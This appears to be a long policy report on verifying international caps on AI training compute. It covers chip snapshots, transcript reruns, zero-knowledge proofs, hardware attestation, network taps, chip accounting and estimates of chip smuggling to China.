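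A similar question arises when a developer trains a model in stages. If the developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and later uses another 9 × 10^25 to improve it, a limit per run allows both stages, but a limit on the model's cumulative compute doesn't. The cumulative rule seems clearly better, but it requires the developer to keep a reliable history of every model it builds on, including models it got from somebody else. MIRI's draft avoids part of this work by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for any training after pre-training and applying the same limit to all further training of models that existed before the treaty.

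An agreement has to define how operations are counted, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many with 8-bit ones. If an agreement counted everything as 16-bit equivalents, a developer that switched to 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations under the same limit. MIRI's draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers wouldn't allow a developer to perform more operations.

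### When the same compute buys more

States would limit training compute because they care about what the resulting model can do, but the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing, and definitions can't solve that problem.

One reason is that a model can now use more computing after training. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on certain science and mathematics tests, a model of similar size without this ability would have needed ten times as much training compute to do equally well. A reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore match an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on those tests, although only the second would exceed the limit. The advantage may be smaller on other tasks.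 A report on the training run doesn't show how much computing the owner will give the model when using it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model too. They expect rules based on training compute to go out of date quickly, and doubt that a regulator could easily keep updating them. They would regulate companies rather than individual models, focusing on the large ones that build the most powerful systems. An agreement could borrow this idea by requiring these companies to report on everything they do with their chips, as Lifland proposes. It would still need to cover government laboratories and smaller companies that catch up.

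Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant. If the compute needed halves every year, the limit would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 3.3 years, and to 10^24 in about 6.6. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the first drop would have to come within about 2.2 years.

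Lowering the reporting threshold makes verification harder. At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 30,000 chips about 96 days, while a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 300 chips the same time. Far more sites can house 300 chips than 30,000, and each would have to file reports that somebody checks. Reports on training compute are therefore most useful while the models that worry governments still need very large clusters.

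The parties also have to decide who may lower the limit. *Keep the Future Human* gives this power to the international agency. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agency could lower it immediately in an urgent case, but after 30 days the change would need the approval of a council of 15 states. Governments may be reluctant to let an official change a limit they have negotiated, especially when the change stops their own laboratories from doing work that was legal the day before. But if every change needed every party's consent, the state that benefited most from the old limit could block a lower one.

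MIRI would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow the decline in the compute needed for a given capability. But this restriction would be much harder to verify than the cap, because a new algorithm can begin as a few lines of code and a small experiment, and developing it may take no more compute than permitted work.

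## Proving how much computing power a training run used

A cap on training runs is easier to check than a restriction on research, but so far the developer has supplied every figure in the calculation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first full design for checking such figures against evidence from the chips. In this design, the chips occasionally save traces of what they computed, and the developer has to show which training run produced each trace.

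### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds some of the model's weights (its parameters). In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments. It copies the weights in memory to the owner's storage and calculates a hash of them, a digital fingerprint like those inspectors used for Iraq's hard drives. The chip keeps the hash where only the firmware can write. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew them could swap in a harmless model's weights just beforehand.

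Inspectors later find only the hash, since the owner keeps the weights. A piece of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, so practically no other training run would produce the same piece. But the hash doesn't show how large the model was or how long it had been training. The developer must therefore keep a training transcript, which records the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model (checkpoints). For every hash inspectors find, the developer must produce the transcript of the run that led to the hashed weights.

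The verifier can calculate from the transcript how much computing the run had used. If the transcript shows a model with 500 billion parameters that had processed 40 trillion tokens by the time of the snapshot, the run had already used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and broken the example limit of 10^26 FLOP. A developer that refuses to explain a snapshot also fails the inspection. Shavit compares this with a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

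### How many chips to inspect

Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their protections, but would probably leave physical damage. Inspectors therefore have to examine some chips in person, in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial number against a register of chip owners, read the stored hashes and look for tampering, and a single chip from an illegal run is enough to expose that run.

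Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Snapshots from the first half of the run are harmless, because the developer could have stopped there and kept within the limit. Suppose it spreads the second half over a year. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without a pause, so this half occupies about 3,170 chips, or 3.2 percent of the total. He also assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, which gives a chip that worked on the run all month a 95 percent chance of holding at least one snapshot from that month. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3 percent chance of exposing the run. To find at least one such chip with 90 percent probability, inspectors need n chips, where

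(1 − 0.03)^n = 0.1

This gives about 75 chips a year, or one or two a week. Real chips work well below their peak speed, so the run would use more of them and be easier to find. A run that stops just above the limit is much harder to catch, because few of its snapshots are incriminating.

The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips. If the same run could be anywhere among 10 million H100s, inspectors would need to check about 7,600 chips a year. They would need to check more if the compute limit were lower, and published proposals set the limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors,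 compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That makes the scheme look feasible, but nobody has tested how long it takes to check a chip for tampering by a foreign intelligence service.

### What researchers have built since

The central problem Shavit listed is still unsolved. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant circuits and trustworthy monitoring firmware needed for such logging do not yet exist. Many chips already in use also lack the security features that Shavit's design requires, and owners may not be able to add them.

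Interest in AI verification has grown. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a blog post by the engineering firm Amodo, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI. Most of the work concerns three ways of showing that a transcript or log is true.

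| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | What the verifier learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning parts of the training | The recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. | Both sides trust the computers that do the rerun, and a false transcript is expensive to forge. | Only whether the results match, if the rerun happens in a sealed facility. | Ordinary chips can do it, but forgers have beaten early versions. |
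| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer carried out certain training steps, or the finished model reaches a certain score. | The cryptography is sound, and something independent links the proof to real chips. | The claim itself, and often how the training works. | Systems can prove single steps of light fine-tuning, but not the full training of a large model. |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded certain software or recorded certain figures. | The manufacturer is honest, and nobody has extracted the chip's secret key. | Whatever the chip signs. | Chips with a protected mode are on sale, but none keeps a trustworthy log of training. |

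### Rerunning parts of the training

A verifier can test a transcript by starting from one checkpoint, training on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier picks segments at random. If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of missing all of them. If the run has 100,000 equal segments, those 300 checks use 0.3 percent as much computing as the original training.

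A developer could hide the first half of a run without falsifying any segments. It could submit the true record of the second half and claim that the halfway model was the random set of weights from which training began. Every segment would pass. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring developers to generate their starting weights from a short number, the seed, by a public procedure, so that a half-trained model can't pass as a starting point.

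The developer would then have to connect the real starting point to the halfway model with one false segment. In a transcript of 100,000 segments, 300 random checks would have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. The verifier should therefore also compare neighbouring checkpoints throughout the transcript and rerun any segment in which the weights changed unusually much. To avoid a large jump, the developer would have to spread the change over many false segments, and random checks would be likely to find at least one of them.

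This kind of checking began as a way to settle who owns a model. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which the owner shows a history of the training that a thief with only the finished model would not have. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, reruns some segments of the training, and accepts the history if each result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. Other researchers soon found ways to forge histories that passed.

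A state that breaks an agreement is a more dangerous forger than a thief because it has the true training history and may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than it used to train the model. Shavit therefore defined a stricter standard, "proof-of-training-transcript". The test must accept nearly every true transcript, and nobody should be able to produce a substantially different transcript that passes without using more than a specified amount of computing. Shavit had no method that met this standard and thought one might be a long way off.

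Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed "proof-of-training-data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training. The verifier also checks the batches of text listed in the training transcript. For a short time after training on a batch, a model predicts that text better than similar text. If a listed batch shows no such effect, the developer probably did not train on it. The test is less useful against a developer that trained on more text than it reported, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test.

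Even an honest rerun of a training run rarely matches the original exactly. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training chips split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The small differences this causes grow as training continues.

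A verifier can limit this growth by starting each rerun from a recorded checkpoint and accepting small deviations. But a strict tolerance would reject honest developers' runs, and loosening it makes forgery easier. Repeating the training from a different random start would not help either, because honest runs with different starts produce different but equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out.

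Developers could instead make the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that an honest rerun matches the original to the last bit. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that this slows training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Developers often split the individual layers of large models across chips, and in that case existing software for fixed-order addition loses 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth between those chips. The preprint proposes new software to avoid this loss.

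Exact reruns would also save storage. One checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 of them would need 81 petabytes. A developer could publish the hash of every checkpoint but store only every tenth one, then regenerate the others when the verifier asks for them. The 300 checks would then use about 1.7 percent of the run's computing instead of 0.3 percent, because checking one segment would mean rerunning five or six on average. If the developer stored only every hundredth checkpoint, the checks would use about 15 percent.

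### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Rerunning the training requires a computer that both sides trust with the developer's data. A zero-knowledge proof, the mathematical counterpart of the neutron test for warheads, lets the developer do the work on its own machines and send the verifier only a short proof of the result.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, and training is a particularly long calculation. Each training step runs the model to make predictions, works backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training involves randomness and that each step depends on the ones before it.

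The first practical proofs covered little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) describes what it calls the first system to prove the training of deep neural networks, for models with tens of millions of parameters. A year later, Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network, so a run of a million steps would take about 28 years to prove. The more recent VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters, but it covers only a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

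*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how to combine the proofs of single steps into one certificate for a whole run. The certificate is easy to check, but somebody still has to produce a proof for every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that zero-knowledge methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

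The fastest recent systems don't prove the training steps at all. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove how well a finished model scores on a test. The auditor chooses the test questions after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. This could support a rule on model capabilities, but it doesn't help verify a compute limit, because a model with a given score might have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train or, with worse algorithms, 5 × 10^26.

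In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an opinion piece on a Tsinghua University website, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Cryptography can do this for small computations and single steps, but doing it for the training of a large model is still a research goal.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is the most direct attempt to prove compliance with a compute limit. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while separate devices record fingerprints of the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step, and the developer reruns it on ordinary chips. The proof covers only a random sample of the numbers in that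 step, so it takes much less computation than proving every operation. With a sample of 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 percent of all the numbers is about 10^−20.

The proof for each step also carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ 10^26

Here f(t) is the number of operations in step t and F(t) is the total so far. If the total exceeds the limit, the developer cannot produce a valid proof. The auditor sees the agreed limit and the result of the check, but not the description of the training procedure.

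Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has measured either figure on a large run. They also call proving the backward calculation the riskiest part, and say nobody has done it for a model with more than a million parameters. This is hard to reconcile with their description of *zkDL* and VeriLoRA. They may mean that earlier systems proved a simplified version of the arithmetic, while their design would have to prove the arithmetic the chips actually perform. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, so it would miss a growing share of the computing that a limit should count.

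Most of these systems also provide less secrecy than the term "zero-knowledge" suggests. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a typical proof of training hides the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which calculation it is checking. That procedure is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the description of the procedure private, which would solve this problem if it works at scale.

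### Signed statements from the chips

An attestation is a signed statement that a piece of hardware makes about what the hardware is or what it has run. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and vouches for a matching public key. The chip uses the secret key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If that software counts operations or takes Shavit's snapshots, the chip can sign those records too, and the verifier receives them without visiting the site.

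Some of this technology is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips support confidential computing, a mode that shields data from the machine's operator and can attest to what is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware could verify some agreements, while others would need major investment in infrastructure. The report describes confidential computing as usable today on a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity. The largest training runs of two rival powers are extremely sensitive, so that assessment does not cover them.

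A verifier that relies on attestation has to trust the manufacturer, which could have kept copies of the keys or could have approved firmware with a secret way to switch off the log. A government checking companies at home may reasonably accept that risk. But if China were checking an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, it would have to believe that Nvidia had not helped the American government falsify the record. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips in China. An inspected side that uses foreign chips has to trust the manufacturer too, because the chips could leak that side's secrets.

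Shavit suggests that manufacturers publish the designs of their security circuits so that a distrustful government can look for backdoors. The government would still need to know that the chips in the data centre match the published design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that new chips built for verification would take six to ten years to design, certify and install.

Another approach avoids chips that both sides have to trust. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, proposes attaching simple devices to a data centre's network cables. These devices hash the data passing through and give the verifier only the hashes. Each side can supply its own device for the same cable, and if one device reports a false hash, it will not match the other's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)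 develops a similar method for all data entering or leaving a computing cluster. An auditor can later demand a sample of the original data and have it checked in a facility that keeps it private.

These taps would work with existing chips, without waiting for new ones. But they don't capture what happens inside a single server, and they need guards and cameras to stop anyone from laying a second cable around them. Cankaya's draft treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for the private facility, but he has since called the draft outdated because the proofs may become practical sooner than he expected.

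### What else the chips were doing

A perfect proof that a declared run used 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP shows only that the chips did at least that much work. In the earlier example, 30,000 chips performed this run in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. But the developer might really have achieved 60 percent and finished in 60 days, leaving 30 days in which the chips could do another 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used that time to improve the same model, the total would be 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the limit, yet every segment in the transcript would still be genuine. A verifier that reruns segments should therefore time them, to see whether the declared work could have kept the chips busy for as long as the developer says.

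To show that the chips did nothing else, the developer has to account for nearly all of their time, including small experiments, work for customers and idle periods. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. An illegal run of 10^26 FLOP would take up 8 percent of that, so if the developer can account for 95 percent of the chips' time, the remaining 5 percent is too little for the run. With a million chips, the same run takes up only 0.8 percent, and the developer has to account for more than 99 percent. A government could also divide the run among several companies, so the calculation has to include all the declared chips in the country, though it does not cover undeclared ones.

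Shavit's snapshots provide this kind of account by sampling. Any chip can hold a snapshot from any moment, and the developer must be able to explain each one, even if it came from a tiny experiment. But AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to recognise which jobs are AI training, so he accepted that some chips would have to be exempt for now. If an owner of 100,000 chips could exempt a tenth of them, those 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days at 40 percent utilisation.

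A meter on the power cable could help check how much computing was done, since every operation uses electricity and the meter doesn't depend on the owner's software. Kimpson and colleagues tested how well this works against an operator that is trying to cheat. The operator controls the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which affect how much energy an operation uses. Suppose the declared work could use anything from 80 to 100 units of energy. The verifier has to accept a reading of 100, so the operator can do the declared work with 80 units and use the other 20 for hidden work. The hidden work can also use less precise numbers, which take less energy and time.

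Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips showed that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing. The limit was much tighter under the assumption that the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and measure its power consumption. A power meter is therefore useful alongside reruns but a poor replacement for them.

The verifier could also give the chips tests that leave little capacity for undeclared work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timed puzzles and memory tests for this purpose. A chip that is secretly doing other work should perform worse on them, but the operator controls the hardware and may find ways to fake the results. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a related rule, under which chips may serve existing models to customers but not train new ones. It argues that such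 tests might have to cover nearly all of a chip's computing or memory to slow training substantially, and its author knows of no prototype that does.

### Learning only whether the limit was kept

Governments would be unlikely to accept any of these checks if they exposed a laboratory's training data and weights. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have examined, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its transcript. Later, the developer loads the transcript into the cluster, which checks it against the hashes, reruns some segments, adds up the operations and reports whether the run stayed under the limit.

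Both sides have to read the cluster's program beforehand, because a malicious program could hide part of the weights in its output. This conflicts with another of Shavit's ideas, that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger can't prepare for them. A cautious developer would refuse to run a secret test on its most valuable files. A reasonable compromise might be to publish all the tests but wait until the developer has committed to its transcript before randomly choosing which segments to test.

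Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions. Suppose the verifier knows that a run used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and may ask whether the run exceeded any number it chooses. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so after seven answers the verifier knows the size of the run to within about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The agreement should therefore fix the limit in advance and allow only one answer for each run.

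One answer per run still reveals how many runs a laboratory does and when, as Daley warned. The two states could agree on a single answer every three months that covers all the runs in that period. This would hide the pace of the work, but a laboratory whose cluster can pass the limit in six days would have had the illegal model for weeks before the verifier learned of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues admit that an outsider could also infer a model's number of layers and approximate size from the records their system publishes.

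A negative answer is the hardest to handle, because the cause might be cheating, a software fault or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya argues that the parties must agree beforehand on steps for finding the cause, with each step disclosing more than the last. Otherwise a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and a suspicious rival could treat any malfunction as a violation. Under these steps, an honest developer might have to open its files because of a broken chip, so it would want to know how often this happens before its government signs an agreement.

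*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines these questions from both countries' perspectives, and its authors include Chinese and American researchers. The Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation, published it on 24 November 2026. The paper describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. This fits the methods above, which depend on one another. For example, a zero-knowledge proof needs a network tap to connect it to real chips, and people have to guard the tap. The paper also says that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies.

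## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

A network tap or a power meter can help a verifier account for the work in a known data centre, but neither detects chips anywhere else. To rule out a secret cluster, the verifier has to know how many AI chips exist and where they all went.

### Balancing the chip accounts

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they are separate objects that can each carry a serial number. If an agreement requires chip makers to report how many they produce, sellers to report every transfer, and data centres to report what they hold, the verifier can compare the number of chips produced with the number still accounted for.

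In an invented example, makers have produced 1,000,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Data centres declare 930,000 of them, another 40,000 are in transit, and owners have scrapped 20,000. The number missing is

1,000,000 − 930,000 − 40,000 − 20,000 = 10,000

At 40 percent utilisation, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The missing chips could therefore reach the example limit of 10^26 FLOP in

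10^26 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 290 days. Losing track of 1 percent of the chips would be enough to allow an illegal run within a year.

The more chips are missing, the less time the verifier has to find them. With 1,000 missing chips, a run would take about eight years, and the chips would probably be obsolete before it finished. With 100,000, it would take 29 days. If the verifier balances the accounts once a year, about 7,900 missing chips could complete a run between balances. If it does so every three months, a cheat would need about 32,000. If the verifier then takes another three months to find the chips after noticing they are gone, annual balances give the cheat 15 months, and about 6,300 chips are enough.

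Honest owners also lose chips and make clerical errors. Serial numbers show which chips are missing and who had them last. Scrapped chips need particular attention because owners have little reason to keep good records of equipment they consider worthless, as with South Africa's depleted uranium. If half of the 20,000 scrapped chips still worked and were used with the missing ones, the run would take only 145 days.

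The accounts can also balance when they are false. The data centres in the example could declare 940,000 chips, including 10,000 that are somewhere else, and nothing would seem to be missing. To expose this, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. With 216 checks, they would have a 90 percent chance of asking for at least one chip that isn't there.

### Following chips from the factory

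In 2023, Baker worked out how inspectors could verify such accounts. Under his scheme, states would give every advanced AI chip an identifying number and report the locations of the chips and the machines that make them to an international organisation. Chips could be only at declared factories, storage sites, data centres and scrapping plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. He then lists the ways a state could remove chips from the accounts and how inspectors could detect this.

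| How a state could obtain hidden chips | How inspectors could notice |
|---|---|
| A declared factory reports fewer chips than it makes. | Instruments on the machines count output, and monitors at the exits check what leaves. |
| A declared factory contains undeclared machines. | Inspectors compare the building with its floor plan and look for purchases of extra machines or materials. |
| The state builds a secret factory. | Satellites look for construction, and suppliers report their sales. |
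| Somebody removes chips from a data centre or store. | Inspectors ask to see randomly chosen chips, and cameras watch the rest. |
| Chips disappear on a journey. | Cameras travel with the chips, and inspectors check them on arrival. |
| An owner falsely reports that it has scrapped chips. | Inspectors watch the destruction, or the owner must store the chips until they are obsolete. |

A state could also hide chips inside a declared data centre. It could leave them unlisted among thousands of others in a server room, put them in a storeroom or a secret room, or move them from room to room ahead of the inspectors. Baker proposes counting the chips, searching the other rooms, and posting inspectors at the exits during a visit.

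Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large hidden stock of chips: two or more against each way of obtaining them, two or more against each way of hosting them, and informants. If each of five layers had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, a cheat would escape all of them about 3 percent of the time. But a government that can deceive the cameras at one site can probably do the same at another, so the real protection is probably weaker. Baker tentatively considers the scheme highly reliable, though he offers it as an illustration, not a recommendation.

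The scheme depends on there being few places to watch. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They need lithography machines that can print extremely fine circuits, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. A secret factory would have to obtain these rare machines or manage without them, so secret production is much harder than hiding chips that already exist.

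### What the inspections might cost

Baker compared the burden of his scheme with that of IAEA inspections, which states already accept. The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, and not all of these centres had advanced AI chips. Even at the highest estimate, inspectors could have visited each centre about three times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total.

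He roughly estimated that IAEA inspectors check around 165,000 seals and other items a year. For chips, he assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion, far above the real number, and a violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one used in the violation.

Inspections also interrupt work. If each nuclear power plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, the world loses about 0.002 percent of its economic output. Baker estimates a loss of 0.006 percent for chips, assuming that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day. His estimate treats AI chips as if they produced everything in the world economy, so the real share would be smaller.

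These costs look affordable, although Baker warns that the estimates are very rough. The estimates cover inspections of chips whose location the verifier knows, and leave out the costs of searching for hidden chips and building verification features into the hardware. They also depend heavily on how many chips a violation would require. If 1,000 were enough, inspectors would have to examine 5.8 million chips a year.

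### Evidence from outside the accounts

Someone could still have kept chips out of the accounts from the start, so the verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from declarations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and a way to evade each. It groups the methods by whether a state can use them alone, needs access to the suspected state, or needs rules about how companies build chips. The table combines some of these methods and adds intelligence work and separate interviews from a later survey.

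| Check | What could expose a hidden cluster | How a state could evade it | Does it need that state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea. | No |
| Power data | Unexplained electricity use | Put the cluster inside a power plant. | No for espionage, yes for meters on site |
| Customs and financial records | Unusual imports or payments | Use shell companies, older chips or chips made at home. | No, if trading partners share their records |
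| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff or neighbours | Keep the project small and stop staff from contacting the verifier. | No, but the state can obstruct them |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees | Choose loyal staff and prepare their answers. | Yes |
| Inspections | Unlisted chips or machines | Hide the hardware and alter the logs. | Yes |
| Location checks by the chips | A chip outside its declared area | Tamper with the chip or fake its answer. | Usually, and chip makers must cooperate |
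| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacked files | Keep the project secret, as with any military programme. | No |

Customs records can help find undeclared chips because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The difference is consistent with smugglers having sent more than $3 billion of chips to China, but it does not prove smuggling, because countries can classify the same goods differently.

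Chinese importers also had little reason to hide the servers from their own customs officers, since China does not ban the sale of chips that are subject to American export controls. But a government that was itself breaking an agreement could leave such imports out of its published figures. The exporting country's records would then be more useful, provided the smugglers had not falsified them.

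Intelligence agencies have a better record of finding secret nuclear sites than inspectors do. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA investigated mainly because intelligence agencies told it where to look. In Iraq, it was using special powers after the Gulf War. Its ordinary procedures were not the main trigger in any of the four states, although nearly all of these cases involved states without an Additional Protocol in force.

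But a government can't always show its intelligence without exposing the source, and the rival it accuses can call the evidence a fabrication. Inspectors can settle the matter by visiting the site, though the accused state has to consent, either at the time or in advance by agreeing to allow challenge inspections. So methods that don't need consent are mostly useful for finding suspicious sites, and confirming a violation usually requires access.

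In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group the evidence into six layers. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that states could probably circumvent the hardware layers until researchers solve several difficult problems.

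The hardware layers also depend on the inventory, because nobody can attach a tap or a sensor to a cluster they don't know about. Whistleblowers could expose such a cluster, and governments could set up programmes for them now. How well these programmes would work depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are, so a few engineers in a military unit might keep it secret for years.

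Baker and colleagues point out that strong checks in one place do not make up for weak ones elsewhere, because a cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to notice. If the verifier has a 99 percent chance of catching an illegal run in a declared data centre but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret one, a sensible cheat will build a secret data centre. Better proofs about declared training runs would then hardly improve the agreement.

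### How small a hidden site can be

How useful satellites and power data are depends mainly on the size of the site. Scher and Thiergart think that looking for secret data centres may work if each needs more than 50,000 chips. But 5,000 H100s use only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide can already draw more than 10 megawatts, and most data-centre electricity is used for work other than AI. The 10,000 missing chips in the example would fit into two sites of 5,000, which could look like ordinary server halls from above.

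Developers can also train one model at several sites. Google trained its Gemini models in more than one data centre, and researchers are finding ways to do this with less communication between sites. A state could therefore divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that a determined government could afford this even if it made the training run 30 percent more expensive.

However, using more sites increases the chance of discovery. If each of the 20 had an independent 10 percent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. With only two sites, it would be 19 percent. Spreading a run across more sites helps a cheat avoid detection by satellite, but it requires more staff, deliveries and network connections, which informants and spies may notice.

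For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips and treat the search for secret data centres as a backup. This seems right for new chips, but it works much less well for chips that left the factory before anyone was tracking them.

### Chips that nobody is tracking

Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of the millions of AI chips already in use when they wrote. The American order that required owners to report their largest clusters is no longer in force. Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, but buyers may have resold them. The best public evidence of the scale of this problem concerns smuggling to China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

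Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways, one based on indictments and press reports about chips that left the legal trade, and the other on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each might sell.

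Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China depend heavily on guesses about which allegations are true and what share of smuggling is detected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts have not yet ruled on most of them, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI used a middle value of about 25 percent, influenced by research on tax evasion, and a range of 10 to 80 percent. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

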